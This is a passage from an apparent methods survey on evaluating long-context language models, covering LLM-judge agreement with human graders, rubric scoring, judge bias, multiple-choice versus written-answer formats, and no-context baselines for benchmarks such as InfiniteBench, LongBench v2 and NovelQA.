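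Yen and colleagues measured how well the judge agreed with people, using κ. For the InfiniteBench novels, κ was 0.76 on recall and 0.91 on precision. For Multi-LexSum, a set of legal summaries, it was 0.72 and 0.83. They also checked 105 key points that GPT-4o had extracted from 25 legal summaries. All were accurate, and the model had missed a possible key point in only one summary.

These results are good, but the sample is small. The researchers checked ten summaries from each dataset and five key points per summary, so each recall figure is based on 50 judgments. In the example above, changing one judgment would move κ by about 0.04. Most disagreements were about partial matches. The judge tended to accept a summary that left out a detail, such as the name of a government department, while people were stricter. Those details may matter most in a benchmark that tests careful reading.

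Later studies also report good agreement when the judge answers a narrow question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behavior in AI systems, six people checked whether responses broke specific rules. Agreement (κ) was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people.

*Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) has a task closer to long-context question answering. The judge compares an open-ended answer with a reference and returns only "correct" or "incorrect". Two annotators reviewed 300 of these decisions and agreed with the judge 95.8% of the time and with each other 93.7%. However, they saw the judge's decision before making their own, which probably raised the agreement. In an earlier check on a random sample, κ was only 0.61, although both annotators thought the judge was wrong in 2.2% of cases.

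A judge can appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, reports that agreement on the quality of final answers was 0.720 between the judge and people and 0.567 between people. These figures don't show that the judge is better than a careful person, because they are different statistics and the first compares the judge with the average of two annotators, which is less noisy than one person's ratings.

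Running a judge twice or adding a second judge doesn't replace a human check, because agreement among judges is weaker evidence of correct scoring than agreement with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a way to clarify grading instructions without using human grades. It increased the judges' agreement with each other but not with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two judges and nine people rate 300 responses. The people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967, so human inconsistency is unlikely to explain large disagreements with the judges.

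### Rubrics for questions with several good answers

A single reference answer works badly for a question such as why a character leaves home, because a novel may give five good reasons and an answer doesn't need all of them. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and the judge checks the answer against each point.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the more detailed methods for scoring written answers. Its benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, but the method also works for questions about texts. Language models draft a structured description of a good answer that specifies which facts are essential, which lists are optional, and which steps must come in a certain order. Fixed rules turn the description into an average of 15 checks, which people then revise. For an optional list,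 one check might ask whether the answer mentions at least two of seven items.

The judge decides whether the answer meets each check, partly meets it, omits the information or contradicts it. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of these four verdicts, the score is

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

An answer scores 7/10 = 0.70 if it meets six of ten checks, partly meets two and omits two. If it contradicts the last two instead of omitting them, it scores 3/12 = 0.25. The program computes this score separately for essential, valuable and background information, then weights the three results 60%, 30% and 10%.

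Word overlap can't capture this distinction between a missing fact and a false one. In a question about a novel, the distinction would separate a reader who forgot why the character left from one who invented a reason. But the researchers chose the penalty and the weights themselves, and different values could change how models that make different kinds of mistakes rank.

*Agreement Without Alignment* cites a 2026 study in which examples, added context and a separate call to the judge for each criterion tended to improve the judge's agreement with people, but more complex rubrics reduced it.

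### Cost, bias and changes of judge

Grading with an LLM judge is cheap compared with running the test if the judge doesn't read the long text, although LongBench v2 avoids LLM judges partly because of their cost. An English question in InfiniteBench comes with an average of 192,600 tokens. A judge that receives only instructions, the question, a reference answer and a short answer to grade might need 1,000 tokens, about 0.5% as many. Grading a summary takes several calls to the judge, but even 15,000 tokens would be about 15% of the average input for that task.

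Small models can judge some written answers. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 rubric items (κ = 0.76). For most benchmarks, having people check the judge probably costs more than running it.

Bias is a more serious objection. A judge may favor long answers or answers from its own model family, or be too lenient about missing details. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) cites a review of 49 studies in which models often agreed closely with people but problems with bias and hallucination remained. It also cites research on models that judge computer code, whose verdicts varied randomly and depended on the order of the answers.

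Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues tested for bias by having three judges grade the same answers from 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 produced identical rankings, their scores never differed by more than 1.8 points, and neither noticeably favored its own answers. This is strong evidence that detailed checks can limit bias in leading models.

The researchers conclude that no judge favored its own answers, but the results for the third judge, Qwen3-VL 235B, are less reassuring. It scored every model about 4 to 11 points higher than Gemini did. The gap was largest for its own answers, at 11.0 points, and second largest for those of Qwen3-VL 8B, from the same family, at 9.3 points. It also ranked itself above GPT-4o, while the other two judges ranked GPT-4o higher. This could be favoritism, or the judge might be lenient about false statements, which were most common in the two Qwen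 models' answers. Either way, a benchmark using only this judge would have made Qwen models look better.

The third objection is that scores from different judges aren't comparable. In GAMUT, GPT-5.4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 under all three judges. But if one team had graded GPT-5.4 with Gemini and another had graded Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Qwen, GPT-5.4 would have appeared to be behind, 42.6 to 48.3. Verdicts on individual answers can differ even more. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) applied the same pass mark to ratings from GPT-5.4 and an open Qwen model, and their verdicts matched only 73.4% of the time.

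The same problem arises when a company updates or withdraws the model a benchmark uses as its judge. HELMET names an exact version of GPT-4o, so its scores are comparable only while that version is available. An open model is safer because testers can download and keep it. Testers can also save every model's answers and regrade them all with the new judge, which takes fairly little compute because no model has to read the novels again.

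### Answers that need no judge

Benchmark makers can avoid much of this by asking for written answers that a simple program can check. Chen and colleagues' LongBench Pro uses a different metric for each kind of output. Models write their answers line by line after a fixed marker, so the program can separate the answers from any reasoning.

For a calculated number or another answer with one standard form, the program checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the model's answer. This allows extra words but, like the search for masked names, can accept a wrong answer, for instance if the model lists several guesses. Exact match is safer if the prompt specifies the format precisely.

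When the answer is a list, such as all the passages that contradict each other, the program computes F1 over whole items instead of words. InfiniteBench's question about the total cost of A's lunches could be scored this way if it asked for a list of the lunches. If the novel contains five lunches and a model lists six, four of them correctly, precision is 4/6, recall is 4/5 and F1 is 0.73. The same model would probably get zero if the question asked only for the total. The program will have trouble matching items that don't have standard names or numbers.

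LongBench Pro scores orderings by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order. Four events form six pairs, so if the correct order is A, B, C, D and the model answers A, C, B, D, one pair is wrong and the score is 83%. This is more informative than marking the whole answer wrong, but a random order scores 50% on average. A single misplaced event can also halve the score, as in B, C, D, A.

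When the model has to find passages and rank them by relevance, the metric is NDCG@k, which gives relevant passages more credit the higher they appear in the first k results. A relevant passage earns 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.50 in third. The score is the total divided by the highest possible total, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

Summaries don't fit any of these forms. Chen and colleagues provide three reference summaries for each item and combine ROUGE-L with semantic similarity, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning, usually by converting them into lists of numbers and comparing those:

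score = 0.5 × highest semantic similarity + 0.5 × highest ROUGE-L

The program picks the highest similarity and the highest ROUGE-L score separately, so the two can come from different references. Suppose the similarities to the three references are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75, and the ROUGE-L scores are 0.20, 0.35 and 0.25. The result is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.575, which is higher than the summary's score against any single reference.

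This improves on InfiniteBench's metric, because a good paraphrase can get credit for its meaning and has three chances to match the wording. But two texts about the same events may have high semantic similarity even if one reverses who did what, as in the example of Anna and her husband. The ROUGE-L half of the score still depends on wording. When Chen and colleagues assign difficulty levels, they treat a summary as correct if it scores above 0.65. A summary with a semantic similarity of 0.90 would need a ROUGE-L score above 0.40 to pass, so an accurate summary in the model's own words could fail.

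The best metric depends on what the model has to write:

| Output | Suitable metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number, code or fixed string | Exact match | Rejects correct answers in another format |
| Name or short phrase | Exact match with several accepted answers; token F1 for partial credit | Token F1 can reward a wrong answer with similar words |
| Answer of a sentence or more | LLM judge with a reference | Depends on the reference and the version of the judge |
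| Answer with several valid versions | LLM judge with a rubric of separate checks | The rubric takes work to write and check |
| List | F1 over whole items | Items need standard names or numbers |
| Order of events | Pairwise accuracy | Random orders average 50% |
| Ranked passages | NDCG@k | Needs a relevance rating for each passage |
| Long calculation | Number of correct steps before the first mistake | An early slip hides later ability |
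| Summary | LLM judge with key points, checked against people | May be lenient about missing details |

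## Comparing the two formats on the same material

InfiniteBench has both written and four-option questions about one set of altered English novels, which makes it look like a ready-made test of what answer options do to a score. In the first results, the two sets of scores were far apart:

| | Written questions (token F1) | Four-option questions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.22 | 67.25 |
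| Kimi-Chat | 16.52 | 72.49 |
| Claude 2 | 11.97 | 62.88 |
| YaRN-Mistral | 9.55 | 27.95 |

Every model scores much higher on multiple choice, and the top two models swap places. But Zhang and colleagues wrote different questions for the two tasks, 351 for written answers and 229 for multiple choice, so one set may be harder. Written answers are also scored by token F1, which gives correct answers a lower score if they contain extra words. Guessing earns 25% on multiple choice and almost nothing on written answers, so YaRN-Mistral's 27.95 on multiple choice is about chance level.

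The change in first place between the two formats is also weak evidence. Kimi-Chat got 166 of the 229 four-option questions right and GPT-4 got 154. That lead of about 5 percentage points is within the margin of error for the difference, which is about 8 points if we treat the two scores as separate samples.

### Options that replace a search

Zhang and colleagues added options to InfiniteBench's bug-finding task because, without them, none of the models in the early trials could find even an unclosed bracket. With options, a model only has to inspect four functions instead of searching the whole project. In a project with 400 functions, this raises the chance of a correct random guess from 1 in 400 to 1 in 4. A search program can also look up the exact function names in the options, a shortcut that the researchers asked testers not to use. Options about a novel seldom reveal as much, but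 a model can still use the name of a minor character in an option to find the relevant passage.

The researchers hoped that models would eventually answer without the multiple-choice options, and the leading models may no longer need them. Removing the options would be easy because the answer is a function name, which a program can check by exact match.

### What partial knowledge is worth

Options also help a model that can identify only part of the answer. Suppose a question is about the order of four events in a novel, and the model has found only that the wedding came before the fire. Of the 24 possible orders, 12 fit this fact. A model that writes its own answer has to guess among those 12, so it is right about 8% of the time.

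Now suppose the question has four options, and the test maker drew the three wrong ones at random from the other 23 orders. Eleven of those 23 also put the wedding before the fire. The model can reject every option that puts the fire first and guess among the rest:

- No wrong option fits (12.4% of questions): the model is certain to be right.
- One wrong option fits (41.0%): it is right half the time.
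- Two fit (37.3%): it is right a third of the time.
- All three fit (9.3%): it is right a quarter of the time.

0.124 + 0.410 / 2 + 0.373 / 3 + 0.093 / 4 = 0.48

The same fact is therefore worth 48% with options and 8% without. The gap is also wide for models that know more:

| What the model knows | Written answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 25% |
| One event came before another | 8% | 48% |
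| Which event came first | 17% | 71% |
| Which events came first and second | 50% | 93% |
| The full order | 100% | 100% |

Correcting for chance doesn't solve this. It turns 48% into 30%, still more than three times the score for a written answer.

The model's score depends heavily on the distractors. Correctly placing the wedding first is enough to score 100% if none of the three wrong options do the same, but if all of them do, the model is back to guessing and scores 25%.

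### The same questions about novels, with and without options

A fair comparison tests the same models on the same questions in both formats. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) does this with 2,305 questions about 89 English novels, which average more than 200,000 tokens. The annotators, mostly students of English literature, wrote the questions and answers about books they knew. GPT-4 drafted three wrong options for each question, and the researchers rewrote any that meant the same as the right answer. GPT-4 also graded the written answers against the annotators' answers. On a sample of 800 written answers, it agreed closely with human graders (κ = 0.89).

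The middle column below corrects the four-option scores for guessing.

| | Four options (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) | Written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.8 | 62.4 | 46.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 71.1 | 61.5 | 53.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 66.8 | 55.8 | 46.0 |
| InternLM2-Chat-20B | 49.2 | 32.2 | 32.4 |
| InternLM2-Chat-7B | 43.5 | 24.7 | 30.9 |

The options raised scores by 13 to 25 points. Guessing can explain the whole gain for the two InternLM2 models, but the other three still gained 8 to 16 points after correcting for guessing. This fits the example of the four events, because a model that understands more of the book can rule out more options. GPT-4 gained the most, but it had written the wrong options, so it may have been unusually good at spotting them.

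GPT-4 leads Claude 3 Sonnet by 0.7 points on multiple choice, or about 16 questions, which could easily be chance. When the models write their answers, Claude 3 Sonnet leads by 6.8 points, or about 156 questions, which is hard to explain by chance. So multiple choice masked a difference between these two models rather than really reversing their ranking. Favoritism by the judge is unlikely to explain Claude 3 Sonnet's lead, since the judge was GPT-4 and it scored its own answers lower.

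Wang and colleagues also tested people who had read the books, using 100 questions about five novels. These readers scored 90 with written answers and 97 with multiple choice. They did the written round first, so having already thought about the questions may partly explain their higher score in the second round. Even so, their scores were only slightly lower without options, while the leading models' scores fell much more.

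### LongSocialBench: 18 models in the same order

The effect was smaller in a newer comparison in *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, October 2026). The benchmark has 1,462 four-option questions about 94 complete online discussions from Hacker News, Stack Exchange and the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The discussions have a median length of about 73,000 tokens. Some questions are about what a single comment does, such as supporting or reframing a claim. Others are about how a group of replies divides, where a long exchange changes direction, or how one participant behaves in different parts of the discussion.

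Twenty contributors wrote the items. For each item, a second contributor answered the question without seeing the answer key, and a third reviewed any disagreement. The 18 models averaged 43.9% when given the whole discussion, while five human readers averaged 72.4% on a sample of 150 items.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the format by removing the options and asking for a short written answer. They compared the answer's content with the correct option. A count had to be the same, and a sequence had to list the same things in the same order. They ran all 18 models on a sample of items with a mix of skills and sources, but don't report the sample's size. Accuracy was 7.6 points lower than on the four-option version of the same items. The rank correlation between the models' scores in the two formats was 1.00.

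The drop is small partly because many of the answers are easy to guess without options. One question asks how many of a participant's comments use a figure to rebut someone. The answer is three, and few other numbers are plausible, so a guess will sometimes be right. If the sample resembled the whole benchmark, the models scored about 44% with options and 36% without. Correcting the 44% for guessing gives 25%, which is below the 36% for written answers. The models must therefore have earned some points on written answers through guesses or partial knowledge too, unless the distractors misled them on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

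Another sample question shows how answer options can make a question easier. A commenter proposes a crowdfunded billboard to criticize Apple, and the question asks how the ten replies split between support, opposition and a change of subject. All four options put the number of replies that change the subject at two, and each gives a different number of supporters. A model can therefore answer by counting only the supporters, while without options it has to get all three numbers right.

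The perfect rank correlation is surprising. With 18 models, a single swap between neighbors would have lowered it to 0.998, so 1.000 means that no two models changed places. Yet five of the models score between 41.2% and 42.7% on the full benchmark, and chance would normally reorder some of them even in a second multiple-choice test with new questions. The result is good evidence that models far apart in ability keep their order when the answer options are removed, but weaker evidence about models with nearly equal scores.

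### Rankings of models with similar scores

In *OmniVCBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, the rank correlation between multiple-choice and open-ended scores was 0.96 across 11 models. It was 0.955 among the seven open-weight models but only 0.208 among the four proprietary models, though four models are too few for a reliable estimate. Still, a high correlation across models with a wide range of abilities doesn't guarantee agreement among a few of them, and users often have to choose between a few good models.

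Agreement between the formats also varies with the questions. Rosenthal and colleagues compared model rankings under the two formats on several sets of questions about images, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.67 on one dataset, 0.52 on another and 0.09 on a third. When they gave each model its own open-ended answer along with the options, most models scored higher than they had on the open-ended questions, but this didn't consistently restore the open-ended ranking, so the options still influenced the choice.

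Low agreement between the two formats may come from poor scoring of the free answers rather than from multiple choice. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) used an LLM judge's ranking of models as the standard on three sets of image questions. Rankings from multiple-choice versions of the questions had correlations of 0.71 to 0.97 with the judge's ranking, compared with 0.00 to 0.19 for rule-based scoring of the free answers. The comparison assumes that the judge is right, but it suggests that four-option questions can rank models better than written answers scored with a crude metric. This is another reason to be cautious about InfiniteBench's written questions on novels, which are scored with token F1.

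### Disagreement on individual questions

Two formats can produce similar model rankings even if a model succeeds on different questions in each. The most detailed comparison of individual answers comes from an audio test, *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,080 questions in both formats about recordings of ten minutes to more than two hours. LLM judges graded the free-form answers with a rubric that gives most weight to essential facts and less to supporting details.

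Five leading proprietary models chose the right option 68.6% of the time, and their free answers earned an average of 47.6 out of 100. The free answers averaged only 53.8 on questions where the model chose the right option and 34.1 where it chose a wrong one, so choosing the right option did not reliably show that a model had understood the recording. A random free answer from the questions with a right choice has a better rubric score than one from the questions with a wrong choice about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. If the two formats were unrelated, this figure would be 50%.

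The researchers also looked at the clear cases, in which the free answer scored at least 80 or at most 20. The percentages below are shares of all answers, including the 39% that scored between 20 and 80.

| | Good free answer | Poor free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right option | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong option | 6% | 15% |

The two formats gave different results in 41% of clear cases. In most of these, the model was right only when it was given options. On one question about the time of an event, all five models picked the correct time from four options, but none could give it without the options, although two quoted the sentence where the event began. On questions about when things happened, the average rubric score was only 53% of the multiple-choice accuracy. Models scored low on counting questions in both formats, so the options did little to hide that weakness.

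Options can also lead a model to a wrong answer on a question it can answer correctly without them. On a question about the main point of a recording, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four of them then chose a more dramatic wrong option.

The ranking also changed, with Gemini 3 Flash placing fourth of the five models on multiple choice and first on free answers. Part of the disagreement comes from the grading, because a rubric that requires supporting details is stricter than checking a single letter. Some of it may also be specific to audio, since a model reading a novel can identify a moment by quoting the passage and rarely needs to state a time.

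A smaller test on video shows how much partial knowledge a multiple-choice answer can hide. *OVO-S-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,680 multiple-choice questions about places and movement in videos. GPT-5.4 answered 200 of them both with and without options. When only fully correct answers counted, it scored 55.5% with options and 45.0% without. Another 20% of its free answers were partly correct, and half credit for those raised its score without options to 55.0%, almost the same as with options.

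Despite that match, the two formats may have given credit for different questions. Under multiple choice, a partly correct idea earns a full point or nothing, depending on the distractors. More than a third of the free answers that failed the strict test contained something correct, which would help a developer find out what went wrong. The pilot covered only one model, so it can't show whether models would rank differently under the two formats.

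### Showing the options only at the end

Answer options could help a model find the evidence, or they could help it choose an answer once it has the evidence. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) separated these effects by testing three systems that search a video in several steps before they answer. In one condition, the systems had the options from the start. In another, they saw the options only after they had completed the search.

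Across six benchmarks and three systems, showing the options late lowered accuracy by only about one point on average, and the difference was never more than 3.4 points. In these tests, the options mainly helped the systems make the final choice. InfiniteBench's bug-finding task is probably different, because the model can use the options to decide which parts of the text to inspect.

The same researchers tested Gemini 3.6 Flash without a search system. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about what people are doing in videos, it scored 80.6% when given answer options. Two LLM judges accepted only 22.6% and 30.2% of its written answers. But when another model matched each written answer to the closest option, 73.9% of the matches were correct. Most of the rejected answers were closer to the right option than to any wrong one. They were probably too vague, or described the activity at a different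 level of detail from the reference. A large gap between the formats can mean that the question didn't make clear what kind of answer was expected.

The two judges also disagreed. On LVBench, a benchmark of long videos, one judge accepted 63.8% of the same model's free answers and the other accepted 56.0%. This difference of almost 8 points is as large as the effect of removing the answer options in LongSocialBench.

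Testers could wait to show the options for long texts too. The chain-of-thought setting in LongBench v2 already calls the model twice, but it shows the options both times. If testers left them out of the first call, the model would have to reason about the document without hints from the options. The second call would still produce a letter that a program can grade, and testers could read the reasoning from the first call to check what the model had found.

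### Replacing options with a reference answer

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) propose dropping the answer options altogether. The model answers freely, and a second model judges whether the answer matches a reference. They tested this on hard mathematics problems, for which a program can reliably check free answers. They used Scott's π to measure agreement, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's κ does.

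A small matching model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with the program (π = 0.97). A multiple-choice version of the problems agreed far less (π = 0.26), and 85% of the disagreements were problems that the tested model got right only when it was given options. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, reached 0.98 when it had the reference answer and 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without it.

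This experiment uses free-form answers as the ground truth, so multiple choice was bound to do worse. It shows that choosing an option is a poor substitute for producing an answer, which matters if people will use the model to produce answers, but multiple choice may still be a good test of whether a model can recognize a correct reading of a text.

Chandak and colleagues evaluated 17 models on two benchmarks and found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

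The harder problem is that many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. When the researchers kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single right answer, they dropped more than half, and the rest leaned towards science and technology. Removing the options from LongBench v2 would probably require rewriting or dropping many questions, such as those about an author's message, and the rest might test facts more than interpretation.

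It can be easier to write open questions from the start. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) adapted a detective board game in which players explain a crime in their own words, and checked their automatic grader against human assessors. The cases are only 1,900 to 4,000 words long, but the same kind of question could work for a detective novel.

Open-ended questions have problems too. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by giving vague answers or listing several possibilities. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores and being suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher. Changing the grading method also means that new scores can't be compared with older ones. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* replaced its metric for free-form answers with an LLM judge, and the same systems then scored higher, especially on lists and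 longer answers.

### Level, ranking and diagnosis

The format matters a lot for absolute scores, and no fixed discount can convert a multiple-choice score into a written-answer score. Removing the options lowered scores by 7.6 points on average across models in LongSocialBench, 25 points for GPT-4 in NovelQA, and more than 50 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash on EgoSchema. A model that scores 68% on LongBench v2 might answer far fewer of those questions correctly if the options were removed, but we can't say how many without testing it.

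Multiple-choice questions with four options are usually good enough for ranking models that differ widely in ability. When two models score within a few points of each other, a lead in one format doesn't reliably predict a lead in the other. Anyone choosing between them should test both in the format they will use.

Multiple choice is least useful for finding out what a model understood about a particular text, because a model can choose the right letter with only a partial answer, or the wrong letter despite having a good one. Developers who want to know why a model failed need its written answer, even if the published score is based on the letter.

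## Checking whether a question can be answered without the text

A model can sometimes pick the right option without reading the text. To find out how often this happens, testers remove the text and ask the same questions again. This takes little compute, because the text makes up nearly all of the input in a long-context test.

### What each check removes

| Check | What the model receives | What a high score suggests |
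|---|---|---|
| No context | Question and options | The model already knows the answer or can work it out from the wording |
| Options only | The four options | The right option looks different from the distractors |
| Question only | The question without options | The model knows the answer, or few answers are plausible |
| Title only | The title, sometimes with an opening passage | The model recognises the work or knows the subject |

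The no-context check comes first because it shows whether there is a problem, and the other checks help to find the cause. Suppose a model scores 45% with only the question and options. If it also scores 45% with the options alone, the distractors need rewriting. If it scores only 25% with the options alone, it is using the question or its memory of the text. If its score rises further when testers add the title, that suggests memory, because the model can use the title to identify the work.

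A high no-context score shows how much of the full-text score the model could have earned without the text, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored the text when it had it.

### LongBench v2 without the documents

Bai and colleagues gave five models the questions and options without the documents. Each cell below shows accuracy without the text, then with it.

| | All (503 items) | Single documents (175) | Several documents (125) | Learning from a text (81) | Dialogues (39) | Code (50) | Tables and graphs (33) |
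|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.1 / 50.1 | 40.0 / 48.6 | 25.6 / 44.0 | 32.1 / 58.0 | 38.5 / 46.2 | 34.0 / 56.0 | 18.2 / 51.5 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 27.6 / 44.3 | 33.7 / 41.7 | 27.2 / 42.4 | 25.9 / 46.9 | 10.3 / 51.3 | 38.0 / 46.0 | 6.1 / 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.0 / 39.4 | 33.7 / 40.6 | 31.2 / 35.2 | 25.9 / 42.0 | 28.2 / 25.6 | 34.0 / 50.0 | 12.1 / 42.4 |
| GLM-4-9B | 26.2 / 30.2 | 30.9 / 30.9 | 21.6 / 27.2 | 18.5 / 33.3 | 30.8 / 38.5 | 34.0 / 28.0 | 21.2 / 24.2 |
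| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8 / 30.0 | 31.4 / 34.9 | 26.4 / 30.4 | 24.7 / 23.5 | 23.1 / 17.9 | 22.0 / 32.0 | 6.1 / 30.3 |

LongBench v2 reports that most models score between 25% and 30% without the text, which it calls comparable to random guessing. GPT-4o scored 33.1%, or about 166 questions right. Random guessing would average 126 and would reach 166 less than once in 10,000 attempts. It is much less certain that GPT-4o does better than a program that always answers C, which would score about 30%, because the margin of error on GPT-4o's score is about four points.

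However, a preference for C can't easily explain GPT-4o's score of 40.0% on single-document questions without the text. When given the document, GPT-4o got only 15 more of those 175 questions right. Bai and colleagues suggest that models had seen some of the documents, novels and code in training. That is plausible, but the models may also have used general knowledge to rule out some of the options. An options-only test would help to separate these explanations.

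After correction for guessing, GPT-4o scores 10.8% without the text and 33.5% with it, so up to about a third of its score above chance didn't require the document. It isn't clear that the text helped the two small models at all. Each answered about 20 more questions correctly with the text, but two independent rounds of guessing would differ by that much about 15% of the time.

GLM-4-9B answered more code questions correctly without the project than with it, but the scores were 17 and 14 out of 50. Two independent rounds of guessing would differ by three or more correct answers over half the time. The other four models scored 8 to 22 points higher with the code. Cutting out the middle of a long project might have confused the smaller model, but 50 questions are too few to show that.

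GLM-4-Plus and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest scores, each getting 2 of the 33 questions about tables and graphs right. Random guessing would do that badly only about once in 200 attempts, so the models probably declined to answer questions about a table they couldn't see. This is an inference, because the published scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers.

If the inference is right, the no-context scores understate what models could get by guessing. GLM-4-Plus also scored only 10.3% on dialogues. Raising its score to 25% in both categories would add about 12 right answers and lift its overall no-context score from 27.6% to 30.0%. Testers can avoid the problem by telling the model to choose the most likely option even if it is unsure, or by giving a quarter of a point for each invalid output. The low scores also can't support Bai and colleagues' conclusion that memory plays little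 part in answering the questions about tables and graphs, because a refusal doesn't show what the model remembers.

These baselines come from five models from 2024. LongBench v2 has been public since December 2024, so a newer model may have seen the questions and answers in training, as well as the documents. Interpreting a score such as SubQ Savant's 68% therefore requires testing the same model without the documents.

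### What LongSocialBench's 38% without the discussion means

Liu and colleagues ran several such checks on their four-option questions about online discussions. The table gives averages for 18 models.

| What the model receives | Accuracy (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 31.5 | 8.7 |
| Title and opening post | 35.4 | 13.9 |
| Question only | 38.0 | 17.3 |
| All comments in shuffled order | 40.4 | 20.5 |
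| Full discussion | 43.9 | 25.2 |

Despite its name, the "question only" condition must have included the options, because a model can't score 38% by picking letters without seeing the options they stand for. This makes it equivalent to the no-context test in LongBench v2. It is less clear whether the "title" condition also included the question. If it did, the title and opening post apparently didn't help.

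Liu and colleagues conclude that the wording of the questions and options is not enough to solve the benchmark. That is true, since the models scored only 38% without the discussion, but they scored only 43.9% with all of it. Taken at face value, about two-thirds of their improvement over guessing came from the questions and options alone. Three of the 18 models scored lower with the full discussion than the average model did without it.

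The comparison isn't exact because the checks used samples balanced by question type and source, while 43.9% is the score on all 1,462 items. The paper gives no full-discussion score for the same samples. If the samples gave equal weight to the six question types, the full-discussion score to compare against would be 46.0%, and the discussion would add 8.0 points instead of 5.9. Either gain is small next to the 72.4% that human readers scored with the discussion.

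Liu and colleagues leave invalid outputs out of the calculation, whereas LongBench v2 counts them as wrong. If models declined to answer the questions they found hardest to guess, the LongSocialBench checks overstate how well the models could do without the text.

The benchmark's sample questions show how a model can answer correctly without the discussion. In one, a comment reports that small software firms have all found paid search advertising less profitable. The question asks which reply offers the same kind of evidence but reaches the opposite conclusion. Only one option describes business owners whose results have held up, so a careful reader can choose it without seeing or remembering the discussion.

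Liu and colleagues separately tested whether models were answering from memory. They compared Stack Exchange pages from 2008 to 2018, which models may have seen in training, with Hacker News discussions from early 2026. Average accuracy was 43.6% on the old pages and 44.9% on the new ones, so the older material gave no visible advantage. But discussions on the two sites are very different, and a difference in difficulty could hide an effect of memory. The researchers accept that the test can't rule out contamination.

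### Clues in the options

If a model sees only the options a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, it might choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that question.

BenchMarker, the tool from Balepur and colleagues, is meant to distinguish shortcuts from cases where a model works out the question from the options. Three language models answer from the options and then guess the question. If they choose correctly but a judge finds that the guessed question doesn't match the real one, the tool reports a shortcut. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, this check lowered the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%. The judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of a validation sample (κ = 0.61).

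The researchers consider it less of a problem when a model infers the question, because it then answers roughly as intended. That is reasonable for a test of general knowledge, but in a long-context test the answer is supposed to depend on the text. A model that reconstructs the question and answers it from memory still hasn't used the text, so the higher figure matters more for these benchmarks.

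BenchMarker also searches the web for each question and its answer, and a model judges whether the exact item appears in the results. Its findings matched those of human searchers 71% of the time. It was usually right when it reported that an item was online, but it missed many items that were. Even a perfect search would miss cases where the question is new but the model learned about the novel in training, which is a common risk in long-context tests.

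Balepur and colleagues checked 12 benchmarks, none of which uses long texts. Removing the items with shortcuts or the items found online didn't change the ranking of ten models across them. Removing items with two or more writing errors, such as unclear questions or implausible distractors, moved some models by up to two places. When GPT-5.2 rewrote faulty TruthfulQA questions to fix them, it introduced a new error in 56% of them.

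Benchmark makers can run the shortcut and writing checks on LongBench v2, since both need only the questions and options. A writing check could help most with the distractors, because the annotators had very little guidance on them.

### Does renaming the characters work?

There seems to be no published test of whether key entity replacement stops models from recognising InfiniteBench's novels. Evidence from other texts suggests that changing names removes only part of the advantage models get from remembering a text, and can make questions harder for unrelated reasons.

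*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) replaced the names in 508 multiple-choice questions about fictional scenes and left the plot and dialogue unchanged. Four of the five models lost 3.5 to 9.7 points, averaged over two sets of new names. The researchers first removed 17 questions that depended on the original names or that they couldn't repair, so broken questions are an unlikely cause. The new names may have kept the models from recalling the stories, or they may have removed hints about a character's rank or personality.

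In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced people, places, numbers and dates in 100 short Wikipedia passages on famous topics. They kept the reasoning the same, for example by preserving the order of events and adjusting numbers so that totals still added up. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower.

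Accuracy fell as the researchers replaced more details, up to about half, and then partly recovered. With half the details changed, the passage contradicts what the model learned in training about people and places it can still identify. InfiniteBench's altered novels may have a similar problem, because Zhang and colleagues replaced only the prominent names. A model that can identify the book from the unchanged text has to handle a conflict between the new names and the original ones, which a reader new to the novel doesn't face.

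Testers could check the novels directly. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in stories, uses five memory tests:

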